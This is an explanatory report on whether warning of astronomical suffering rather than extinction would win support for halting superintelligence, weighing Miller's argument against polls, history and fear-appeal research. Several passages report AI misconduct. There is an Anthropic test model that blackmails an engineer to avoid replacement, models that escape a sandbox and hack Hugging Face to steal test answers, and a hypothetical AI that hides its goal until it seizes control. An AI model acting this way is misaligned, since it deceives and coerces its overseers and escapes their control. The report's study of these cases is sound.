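# Suffering risks as an argument against building superintelligence: strategic and ethical objections

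## What are suffering risks, and what does halting superintelligence mean?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far. Researchers link s-risks mainly to superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Most people who want to halt its development warn that it could kill everyone. Some opponents of superintelligence propose talking less about extinction and more about extreme, lasting suffering, in the hope of winning support for a halt from people whom the extinction argument has not persuaded. Few authors have examined this proposal directly, and most of the relevant evidence and philosophy comes from work on other subjects.

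### Extinction risk and suffering risk

Definitions of superintelligence differ slightly. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public call for a prohibition, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and adds that many leading AI companies aim to build it in the coming decade. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence, which would perform at human level across all cognitive domains and would probably come first.

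An extinction risk is a risk that humanity dies out. Scher and colleagues describe two ways superintelligence could cause this. AI systems might kill people on purpose, for example to prevent them from building rival AIs, or people might die as a side effect of AI systems pursuing goals that don't include human survival. Writers often use "existential risk" to mean the same thing, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined the term, also included any event that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth.

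The two standard definitions of an s-risk compare suffering with different baselines. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, 2016) defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about "suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means large relative to expected future suffering, counting only suffering that people's actions can affect. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) requires the suffering to be severe, astronomical in scale, and vastly greater than all the suffering in Earth's history. If the future is likely to hold vast amounts of suffering that people could still affect, an event could add many times the suffering of Earth's past but only a tiny fraction of the expected total. That event would meet the 2017 definition but not the 2016 one. The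 2017 definition is easier to explain to someone new to the subject because it doesn't require a forecast of future suffering.

Neither definition requires that most beings suffer. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. That is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, and they still count it as an s-risk. Sotala and Gloor therefore sort the possible outcomes by how the suffering compares with everything else:

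- In an "astronomical suffering outcome", only a fraction of the population may suffer terribly, but the population is so large that this outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a "net suffering outcome", lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber lives filled mostly with happiness at some point in time.
- In a "pan-generational net suffering outcome", the same is true of all the lives that will ever exist, so later happiness never makes up the balance.

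They illustrate the comparison with extinction using a deliberately crude sum in which a mostly happy life scores +1, a mostly unhappy life −1, and never existing 0. If unhappy lives outnumber happy ones, the total is negative, and the outcome is worse by this measure than an empty world.

Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, a talk for newcomers, reaches a similar conclusion using a chart with two axes. Scope is the number of individuals an event affects, from one person up to all future generations. Severity is how bad the event is for each of them. A fatal car crash has personal scope and terminal severity. Lifelong torture with no hope of escape has the same scope and is arguably more severe. Human extinction has a far larger scope, because it removes everything valuable from all future generations. Daniel puts s-risks beyond extinction on both axes, because they could affect all sentient life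 in the universe and they add things that are bad in themselves as well as removing things that are good. To illustrate this severity, he cites hens in battery cages, whose lives many people think are worse than no life at all.

On this account, s-risks are a subclass of existential risks. Daniel allows an exception for a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness, which some people might regard as humanity reaching its full potential. He also warns against assuming that the worst risks are the most urgent, because they may be too improbable or too hard to prevent to deserve the most attention.

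Extinction and mass suffering can also occur together, as shown in a table based on one in *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* on the discussion site LessWrong. A "misaligned" AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended.

| | Humanity dies out | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| **Mass suffering** | A misaligned AI wipes out humans, then simulates many alien civilizations whose members suffer. | A misaligned AI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering. |
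| **No mass suffering** | A misaligned AI wipes out humans. | A misaligned AI keeps humans as "pets", which limits their growth but causes no immense suffering. |

Warnings about extinction cover the left-hand column, and warnings about suffering cover the top row. They overlap in the top-left cell. The death of every human would not by itself rule out an s-risk, because the victims need not be human.

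### Routes to mass suffering

Sotala and Gloor, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, describe four main routes to s-risks. An AI could cause suffering as a side effect of pursuing its goals, for instance by running huge numbers of worker programs or simulated creatures that feel pain because that was the most efficient way to do something else. People in control of a powerful AI could use it for deliberate cruelty, out of sadism or a wish to punish. Powerful agents in conflict could threaten to create suffering, and sometimes carry out the threat, to extort concessions from a rival that cares about preventing it. Finally, in a near miss, an AI's goals are almost what its makers intended, so it takes a strong interest in conscious minds but gets wrong what is good for them.

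Daniel thinks deliberate malice accounts for only a small part of the danger. He points out that most wars and factory farms cause enormous suffering without anyone wanting the suffering for its own sake. How likely any of these routes is is a much harder question, and the answer depends partly on whether software can suffer, because many of the scenarios involve artificial minds. Daniel says most current views in the philosophy of mind allow for this in principle, while the guide calls the idea philosophically controversial. If software cannot suffer, much of the risk of suffering as a side effect disappears, but the risk of cruelty to living people and animals remains.

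The guide also describes the suffering of wild animals on other planets, if such animals exist, as a kind of s-risk that requires neither AI nor human involvement.

### Suffering-focused ethics

Much of the writing on s-risks comes from people who hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special or overriding priority to preventing suffering. On the milder views, an act that increases suffering is acceptable only if it also produces a much greater amount of good. Negative utilitarianism is stricter and holds that no amount of good can justify an increase in some forms of suffering. A related view, which philosophers call the Asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy one is at best neutral.

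Althaus and Gloor express the disagreement as a "normative exchange rate", the amount of happiness a person thinks it takes to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. If *r* is that rate, *H* is the happiness the person expects in the future and *S* is the suffering, then work that merely makes it more likely that there will be a future is good by that person's values only if *H*/*S* is greater than *r*. Suppose two people agree on every fact about the future, and both expect ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering. If one has a rate of 1 and the other a rate of 100, the first will think the future well worth protecting and the second will regard it as a loss, solely because their values differ.

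One can care about s-risks without adopting a rate anywhere near 100. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, regards 10^20 miserable lives as exactly as bad as 10^20 happy lives are good, and so has strong reason to prevent them. People who value rights can object that a mind in torment with no means of escape has lost any meaningful autonomy. Those who value flourishing, or the satisfaction of preferences, will find little of either in a future filled with suffering. Sotala and Gloor conclude that any value system that gives weight to preventing suffering has at least some reason to prevent s-risks, which seems hard to deny.

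A moral view can give some reason to prevent s-risks without making them the top priority. Sotala and Gloor say that classical utilitarians might accept astronomical suffering if it came with a still larger amount of happiness, and would reject only futures in which suffering outweighs happiness over all time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide also acknowledges that several prominent moral views would prioritize achieving a flourishing future over preventing s-risks if s-risks are improbable enough. These views differ most on actions that would make extinction less likely but mass suffering more likely, or the reverse. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other, since everyone could agree on those.

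### What a halt would involve

A halt is an enforced stop, temporary or open-ended, to the development of superintelligence. It would not mean switching off the AI people already use. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, have drafted an international agreement that shows how a halt might work.

Under the draft agreement, the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the computation used to train any AI model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The cap is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took roughly four times as much computation. To enforce it, the coalition locates existing AI chips, tracks new ones from the factory, and forbids anyone to keep more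 than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. It also uses sanctions and export controls, and would disrupt forbidden projects if necessary.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that better data and algorithms would continue to advance AI even if computing power stopped growing. A halt would therefore have to control chips and also prohibit some research, including research that would help people evade the controls, such as methods for spreading a training run across many sites.

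Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades and would have to be global. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They acknowledge that a halt would mean losing useful AI capabilities, burdening industry and adding some risk of authoritarian abuse. In November 2025 they judged the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that further progress in AI could weaken it and that the political will did not yet exist.

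### Who wants one

The broadest appeal is a statement that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures.

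*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by September 2026 there were bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and the United Kingdom. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further than the statement because its ban is permanent. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

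The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. Its definition covers any AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" and any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. President Trump used the term even more broadly the same week, when he told the United Nations that his government would from then on call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence" and would encourage it rather than restrain it.

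There have also been small street protests. In November 2026, days before Trump was due to meet China's president Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a US-China treaty against superintelligence. The organisers, a movement named Stop the AI Race, had announced rallies in about 20 cities, according to enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of a *Foreign Affairs* article, sees little hope for now that the two countries will accept binding limits on the pace of AI, and recommends an international standards body in the meantime.

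In public, these campaigners warn mostly about death and loss of control. Michaël Trazzi, the founder of Stop the AI Race, told the San Francisco crowd that companies would build an AI clever enough to kill them all. Some placards bore the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The Future of Life Institute's longer list of concerns includes economic obsolescence, lost liberties, national security and extinction, but not astronomical suffering.

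## Why might suffering persuade people whom extinction has not?

The fullest case for the suffering framing is Miller's *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* (2025), a short post that appeared on LessWrong on 29 October 2025. James D. Miller is an economics professor at Smith College in Massachusetts and, by his own description, an "AI doomer". He thinks that building a superintelligence before anyone knows how to give it human values would probably wipe out humanity. He concedes that extreme suffering is less likely than extinction. His claim is about persuasion, and it rests on six premises:

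1. Warnings of extinction have failed. Leaders grew used to such threats from nuclear war and climate change, and they keep building.
2. Pain holds people's attention in a way that death does not.
3. Fear of hell once changed what elites did. Medieval nobles paid for cathedrals and monasteries, and risked their lives on crusades, to escape damnation.
4. Leaders see an AI that can kill everyone as a power to seize before their rivals do. They would not see an AI that keeps people in constant pain that way.
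5. A ban on causing suffering would give engineers and regulators a rule they can test.
6. The same ban could unite AI safety researchers, animal welfare groups and human rights organisations.

Miller directs this argument at elites. He thinks voters have little leverage because the heads of AI companies don't answer to them and AI advances faster than the election cycle. People already ask AI leaders for their "P(doom)", the probability they give to catastrophe, and he wants people to ask for their "P(suffering)" too. He also uses a narrower idea of suffering risk than the standard definitions. He focuses on large numbers of humans in intense and lasting pain, whereas many scenarios s-risk researchers study involve artificial minds.

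Another of his essays, *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, describes a near miss with human victims, which gives some idea of what a leader would have to picture. Engineers who want an AI to make people happy reward it in training whenever people smile. The AI learns to pursue smiles instead. When it later becomes clever enough to understand the difference, it hides its real goal until it has taken control, then wires everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile, regardless of what they feel.

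Miller's post scored −2 on LessWrong and drew nine comments. Readers there don't seem to dislike the subject itself, since a 2023 post on why people are so complacent about "AI hell" scored 95. But their votes are poor evidence for or against the proposal, because many of them already take extinction seriously, and Miller was writing about people who don't act on it.

### Have the warnings failed?

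In September 2026, ten months after Miller's post, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. His post drew more than 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed him, and the gossip site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. Coxon warned of death but did not mention lasting torment.

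Why this warning drew so much attention is less clear. William Saunders had told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he left OpenAI because he had lost faith in its decisions, and Mrinank Sharma had left Anthropic in February 2026 saying the world was in peril. Neither drew nearly as much. One difference by September was the recent news about AI. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to their test. Anthropic then found that several of its own models had broken into three organisations, as the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts. If these incidents made people more willing to listen to Coxon, then the warnings of 2025 had lacked evidence, which describing a more horrible outcome would not have provided.

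Polls from that autumn show widespread worry about AI. In an AP-NORC survey, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). In NBC's exit poll for the November midterms, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

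These answers don't show that people fear extinction, because someone worried about losing a job could give the same ones. Nearly as many adults in the AP-NORC survey wanted the government to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his first worry was self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, and then said he had no control over what happened. That last remark suggests that he lacks efficacy, the belief that one can do something useful about a threat, and a worse threat would not give him that belief.

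Miller's premise is about elites, though, and he describes them as undisturbed. That was hard to maintain by late 2026:

- In July, Anthropic's co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki signed a statement saying that society might need the option of buying time to deal with the risks (Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*).
- After Coxon's resignation, the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, reported.
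- Democrats in Washington demanded new regulation within days (The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*).

Action has lagged far behind. In September, Understanding AI predicted that there would be no AI legislation before the new year and that nobody would force the companies to change course in the coming months. AI was a major topic at the UN General Assembly and during Xi Jinping's three-day visit to the White House that month (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*), but comments from both governments before the visit suggested they were not close to a deal. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera. So far this is only a request, and such a framework may fall far short of a halt.

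Investors were even calmer. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. The day before, the Center for AI Safety had led a public statement about the risks the company was taking, and by 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed it, including Nobel laureates (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

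Miller is right that the warnings have not produced a halt, but evidence from 2026 counts against his explanation that leaders failed to act because extinction didn't frighten them. Many leaders now say publicly that extinction frightens them, yet they carry on.

His low opinion of voters also looks doubtful. Residents in ten states voted directly on data centers, the buildings that house the computers for AI, and in 44 of the 45 votes with complete counts they backed new restrictions or rejected new projects. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* reports that politicians quickly shifted their positions on data centers to match. Josh Hawley became the highest-ranking Republican senator to support a nationwide moratorium on building them (The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*). This shows elected officials responding to public pressure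 on AI within a single election season, although it doesn't amount to a halt, since companies can build elsewhere.

### Is death not bad enough?

One commenter on Miller's post doubted that warnings fail because "you and all your children and grandchildren might die" sounds too mild. This is a good objection, because if people already think their whole family dying is about as bad as an outcome can be, warning them of a worse one would do little to persuade them. Something else must be keeping them from acting, such as disbelief or a sense that nothing can be done. The same commenter added that suffering risks are even more speculative than extinction, so campaigners would find it harder to justify focusing on them.

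Miller answered with cases in which people had not taken in the warning about extinction at all. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that AI might kill everyone, and people thought he was talking about job losses. Students at Miller's college hated Elon Musk but did not know he had said on Joe Rogan's podcast that the technology he was helping to build might annihilate everyone. Stories about AI's water use got more attention than stories about extinction. Miller concluded that something about human extinction makes powerful people tune out.

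His examples don't quite support that conclusion. A student who has never heard the warning hasn't tuned it out. A clearer warning about death might work just as well as a warning about pain, and Coxon's post is some evidence of this.

Another comment in the thread offered a better explanation for the water stories, which is that AI's water use is measurable and already happening, and that people were already worried about water shortages. The midterms support this explanation. According to the Israeli news site ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), campaigners for regulation succeeded by translating an abstract fear of extinction into everyday problems, above all lost jobs, children's safety online, and noisy, power-hungry data centers next to people's homes. No Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centers between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 campaign. Astronomical suffering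 is further from daily life than extinction is, so the midterms are evidence against Miller's proposal.

One commenter in the thread challenged the idea that the threat of extinction doesn't move people. Many people seem to think of climate change as an extinction risk, the commenter argued, and movements such as Extinction Rebellion have won broad sympathy that way. Miller called this a reasonable point but replied that Republicans detest Extinction Rebellion and controlled the government that would have to act soon. His reply is partly fair, but it changes the subject from what people fear to their opinion of the people warning them.

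Miller's evidence for the claim that pain grips people more than death does is cultural. Readers have returned to Dante's *Inferno* for seven centuries, and Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who failed to help create it, became notorious despite its odd premises. But people can be gripped by the *Inferno* without changing how they live. Miller's own experience may also influence his view. He has had a stroke, and in *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me* he writes that he fears death less than another stroke that would leave him conscious, unable to move and in unbearable pain. Plenty of people would probably agree with him, but which of two fates someone would choose is weak evidence of which one will move them to act, particularly if they think both are remote.

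People who work on suffering risks have also noticed the opposite reaction. Drescher's *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* (2023) gathers possible reasons why so few people concerned about AI prioritize these risks. One is that the subject is so sad that people prefer to ignore it. A related worry is that the rich technology founders who fund the field like exciting long shots and lose interest when they hear too often about averting suffering. These founders are similar to the audience Miller has in mind. Drescher suggests talking about suffering less, for instance by presenting the work as a search for deals that would let our descendants flourish, and then explaining the details so that nobody is misled.

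Another answer in the same discussion is that the worst suffering risks will probably not befall anyone now alive, or any biological being, while extinction would. Miller avoids this problem by choosing human victims, which lets leaders imagine their own children in his scenario. But that choice leaves out many of the victims who make suffering risks astronomical in scale.

A third participant thought that readers of Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail*, in which religious zealots torment the uploaded minds of the dead in virtual hells, were more likely to take the subject seriously. This supports Miller a little, since it suggests that a vivid story helps. But the same participant struggled to think of a realistic reason for anyone but a vengeful religion to inflict suffering on that scale, so a vivid story can hold someone's attention and still seem like fiction to them. These are all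 anecdotes, and the experiments on frightening messages are better evidence.

### Nobles who feared hell

The first reader also complained that talk of hell would make it easier to dismiss the whole subject as religious apocalypse in scientific language. Miller thought the religious connection might help, because the audience has to include the Trump administration. Nobody in the thread had evidence for either view. Faith leaders were among the early supporters of the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition, but the text they signed doesn't mention hell or lasting torment, so their support doesn't show which view is right.

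The historical part of the argument is easier to check. Medieval nobles did spend heavily to save their souls. Jonathan Riley-Smith, a historian of the crusades, read the charters in which departing crusaders sold or mortgaged land to pay for the journey. In *The First Crusaders* (1997) he argued that many of them went out of anxiety about their sins, and that crusading usually cost a family far more than it brought in. This counts against the older view that crusaders were younger sons looking for estates, and gives good support to Miller's claim that the fear was real and that people gave up wealth because of it.

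Donors also had worldly motives. Families who gave land to the Burgundian abbey of Cluny got prayers for their souls, but Barbara Rosenwein argued in *To Be the Neighbor of Saint Peter* (1989) that the gifts also made and renewed ties between the monks and their powerful neighbours.

Miller's analogy is weakened by the fact that the Church offered a knight who feared hell a definite remedy he could carry out himself, such as a gift, a penance or a pilgrimage. In 1095 the Council of Clermont ruled that the journey to Jerusalem, if made out of devotion, would count in place of all other penance. A halt to building superintelligence offers no such remedy, because one company's restraint does little to protect its chief, or anyone else, if a rival carries on. The nobles also believed in hell before any preacher asked them for money, whereas campaigners against superintelligence would first have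 to convince people that the the risk of suffering is real.

The fear of damnation did not make medieval knights stop fighting. They did penance afterwards, or went on crusade and fought other enemies instead. A modern counterpart might be a company that gives generously to safety research while it races to build superintelligence. The closest medieval parallel to a halt on building it is probably the Peace of God, a movement that began in the late tenth century. Bishops had warriors swear on relics to leave clergy and peasants alone, and threatened oath-breakers with excommunication. Historians still disagree about how much violence the movement prevented.

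### Would leaders still race?

Miller argues that for most of history the ability to kill more people has been an advantage, so leaders who hear that AI could kill everyone think of it as a weapon and want to get it first. But an AI that ruled humanity and kept people in pain would look to them like a trap.

Coxon, who worked at Anthropic, explains it differently. He wrote that his colleagues understood the stakes well but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first despite the risk (Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*). Trump makes a similar argument about countries and has resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. People can reason like this without finding the power to kill attractive, as long as they think that someone will build superintelligence anyway and that their own side would be more careful.

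A worse outcome can make this reasoning stronger, because it increases the expected benefit of beating a careless rival. Suppose the head of a company puts the chance of disaster at 10% if the company wins the race and 20% if a rival does. Winning then cuts the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. If the disaster is death and counts as 100 units of harm, winning prevents 10 units on average, but if it is torment and counts as 1,000 units, winning prevents 100.

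A worse disaster does count in favour of stopping when the choice is between superintelligence and no superintelligence. But leaders face that choice only if they can trust their rivals to stop too, which depends on treaties and inspections. Some company leaders have signalled that they would slow down if their rivals did. Anthropic had proposed an industry-wide slowdown in June, as the Center for AI Safety noted at the time. Leaders in this position still need an agreement, and it isn't obvious that more fear would produce one.

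Miller has a partial answer, although he doesn't present it as one. He argues that giving good values to just one AI could make matters worse, because other AIs could then torture humans to blackmail it. He also expects competition to lead to cruelty. He writes that Cortés, competing with rival Spaniards, tortured Aztecs because terror was the quickest way to get resources. Competing AIs might treat people the same way as long as human labour was worth having. A leader who accepted all this would no longer count being first with a well-behaved AI as winning, and the figure of 10% would have to go up. But the leader would have to believe several uncertain claims about how superintelligences would deal with one another, more than an extinction warning requires.

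Horror alone may not stop a race to build a dangerous technology. Most people find germ warfare repulsive, and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons. But it kept developing them in secret until around the end of the Cold War, partly because its leaders suspected the Americans of doing the same.

### A rule against causing suffering

Miller wants the rule to be "never build AI systems that can cause sustained human suffering". He would place it beside existing prohibitions on torture, biological weapons and the first use of nuclear weapons. The nuclear example is a mistake, or at least an exaggeration, because no treaty specifically forbids first use and the United States has never promised to refrain from it. The ban on torture is real, but it forbids the act, not making things that someone could use for it, such as ordinary hand tools.

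That difference matters because of the word "can". An AI agent able to break into a hospital's computers could cause sustained human suffering, and the agents that escaped in July 2026 had already broken into several companies. Taken literally, the rule goes far beyond halting superintelligence and forbids much of the AI people use today. It also sets no threshold, so a regulator would have to decide how long suffering must last to be "sustained", how bad it must be, and whether an AI that helps a human torturer counts as the cause.

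One could read the rule less strictly, as a ban on systems that *would* cause such suffering. Applying it would then require finding out what a system would do once it had the power to cause that suffering. Miller himself explains why this is so hard in *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, where he compares developers to King Lear, who divided his kingdom according to how well his daughters flattered him. A capable AI will be able to predict what its examiners hope to see, so its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it would behave in charge.

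Miller offers two other versions. The first would ban systems that allow "long-term forced obedience", which is closer to describing a prison or a police state than a property an engineer can measure. The second seems much more useful. If a system makes threats, simulates pain or manipulates people's emotions to keep control, regulators should treat that behaviour as a failure in itself and step in without first settling how likely extinction is.

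Inspectors could apply some of this now. Miller describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave an AI access to a fictional company's emails, which indicated that another model would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The AI often threatened to expose the affair to avoid being replaced. Anyone reading the transcript can see that the AI made a threat to keep control, and Miller's rule would have given a regulator grounds to act immediately. But the rule would miss a system that behaved well until it no longer needed to, which is the case that worries Miller most.

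The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute avoids these problems by capping the computation used to train a model. Inspectors can estimate that figure before the model exists, without a theory of suffering or a view of the model's intentions. The cap is crude, but it would have the effect of a halt. A campaign could use suffering to explain why the cap matters without mentioning suffering in the law.

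Miller sees another benefit in discussing these risks openly. AI models learn from what people write, so a society that publicly rejects cruelty would add that attitude to their training data. He calls the effect weak but cumulative. Training data could also teach the opposite lesson. Miller partly acknowledges this when he warns that an AI might learn from it that threats work, and he quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who said that models tend to do better when people threaten them. A large public literature on how an AI could control humanity through pain would presumably enter the training data too.

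### Who would join

Miller argues that AI safety researchers, animal welfare groups and human rights organisations could all support a demand for "no hellish outcomes", because they all study systems that optimise for a target regardless of the suffering this causes. The argument has some merit. Drescher thinks concern about involuntary suffering is probably as widespread as aversion to death, but reports that some people avoid the subject because they assume only negative utilitarians care about it. A broader coalition might help to correct that assumption.

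No such coalition has formed so far. According to ynet, the one that fought the midterms brought together technology policy veterans, consumer advocates, antitrust groups and AI engineers who feared the technology that had made them rich. They could work together because each had a present-day complaint about AI companies. A human rights organisation might well find similar common ground in opposing surveillance or police use of AI, without needing to discuss superintelligence.

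Animal welfare groups would have particular difficulty with Miller's rule because it protects only humans. Like Daniel, he uses factory farming as an example of terrible suffering without malice, and he calls it a crisis that leaders already understand. The example shows well how such suffering can arise, but it fits his main claim poorly, because leaders have known about factory farms for decades and most governments still allow them. Dropping the word "human" would make the rule more attractive to these groups, but it would also bring the meat industry into the argument, and any AI that helps run a poultry shed might then break the rule.

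## Do frightening messages change what people support?

A limited search found no study that compares how warnings about extinction and warnings about lasting torment from AI affect support for a halt. The evidence is therefore indirect. Most of it comes from health campaigns and climate messages, with some from research on belief in hell and a few tests of AI messages that mention extinction but not suffering.

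### Threat and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. The communication researcher Kim Witte published the best-known account of how such messages work, the extended parallel process model, in 1992. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If it seems minor or remote, they lose interest. If it seems real, they become afraid and go on to judge whether the recommended action would remove the danger (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

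When frightened people think a recommended action will work, they try to deal with the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. If they see no way out, they try to deal with the fear instead, by putting the subject out of their minds, deciding that the warning is exaggerated, or getting angry with whoever gave it. A scarier message works less well than a mild one on people in this second group because it gives them more fear to get rid of.

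Warning people about extreme suffering makes the threat seem more severe. It may also make the threat seem less likely, since even Miller thinks extreme suffering is less probable than extinction, and it doesn't make people more confident that the threat can be averted. If Witte is right, these warnings should help persuade people who already think a halt is achievable and backfire with people who don't.

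In the largest test of these ideas, fear appeals worked better than their critics expect. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 papers covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was *d* = 0.29, where *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. This means the average person who saw a fear appeal moved further in the intended direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

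Messages that stressed severity and susceptibility worked better, which is a point in favour of the suffering framing. Messages that included a statement about efficacy also worked better, with an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for conditions under which fear appeals backfire, pushing people away from what the message recommends, and found none.

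This fits poorly with Witte's model, which predicts that frightening messages work badly when efficacy is low. But an earlier meta-analysis, published by Witte and Mike Allen in 2000, found that strong fear appeals with weak efficacy messages produced the most defensive reactions. The two results can both be true, because a message can make some people defensive and still move the average in the intended direction. Still, the popular claim that scaring people without offering a solution makes them do the opposite seems too strong.

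Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people in total. Fear appeals had a stronger influence when they explained that the recommended action works, for example that a vaccine is the best protection against tetanus. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no detectable difference. A campaign for a halt might therefore do better to explain how inspectors could verify a treaty than how easy it is to email a senator. This inference goes well beyond the data, though, because a vaccine protects the person who gets it, while an email to a senator protects nobody unless many other people and several governments also act.

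This research is a poor guide to how much warning about suffering would add to warning about extinction. Most of the studies compared a frightening message with a mild one or with none, so the figure of 0.29 describes the gain from frightening people at all. Going from "everyone dies" to something worse is a smaller step, and its effect is probably smaller too.

The studies also measured intentions much more often than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study checked whether people then got vaccinated. It used a flipchart about tetanus, with or without frightening material, and uptake was the same either way.

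### Gloomy climate messages

Climate change is a closer comparison than tetanus, because the danger seems distant and no one can avert it alone. The best-known evidence that gloomy climate messages backfire is Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). The paper starts from the idea that many people need to believe the world is just, meaning that people mostly get what they deserve. A warning that innocent children will suffer contradicts this belief, and people can protect the belief by rejecting the warning.

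In the first experiment, 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, read an article about global warming that gave the same scientific facts but ended with either devastation or possible solutions. The hopeful version made students less sceptical about global warming, while the bleak one made those who believed strongly in a just world more sceptical. In the second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences that described the world as either just or unjust and then watched frightening climate videos. Those given the just-world sentences were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

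These experiments are small, and researchers have often failed to replicate results from sentence-unscrambling tasks like the one in the second. But if the explanation is right, it counts against the suffering framing, because few things contradict a just world more completely than endless torment for people who did nothing to deserve it.

A much larger study found that the effect of gloom depends on what one measures. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a team that included Willer, tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage from a literary text. The researchers then measured four things:

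- **Belief in climate change.** The best intervention, which made climate change feel closer, raised belief by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale.
- **Support for climate policy.** Writing a letter for a child to read in the future did best, at 2.6 points.
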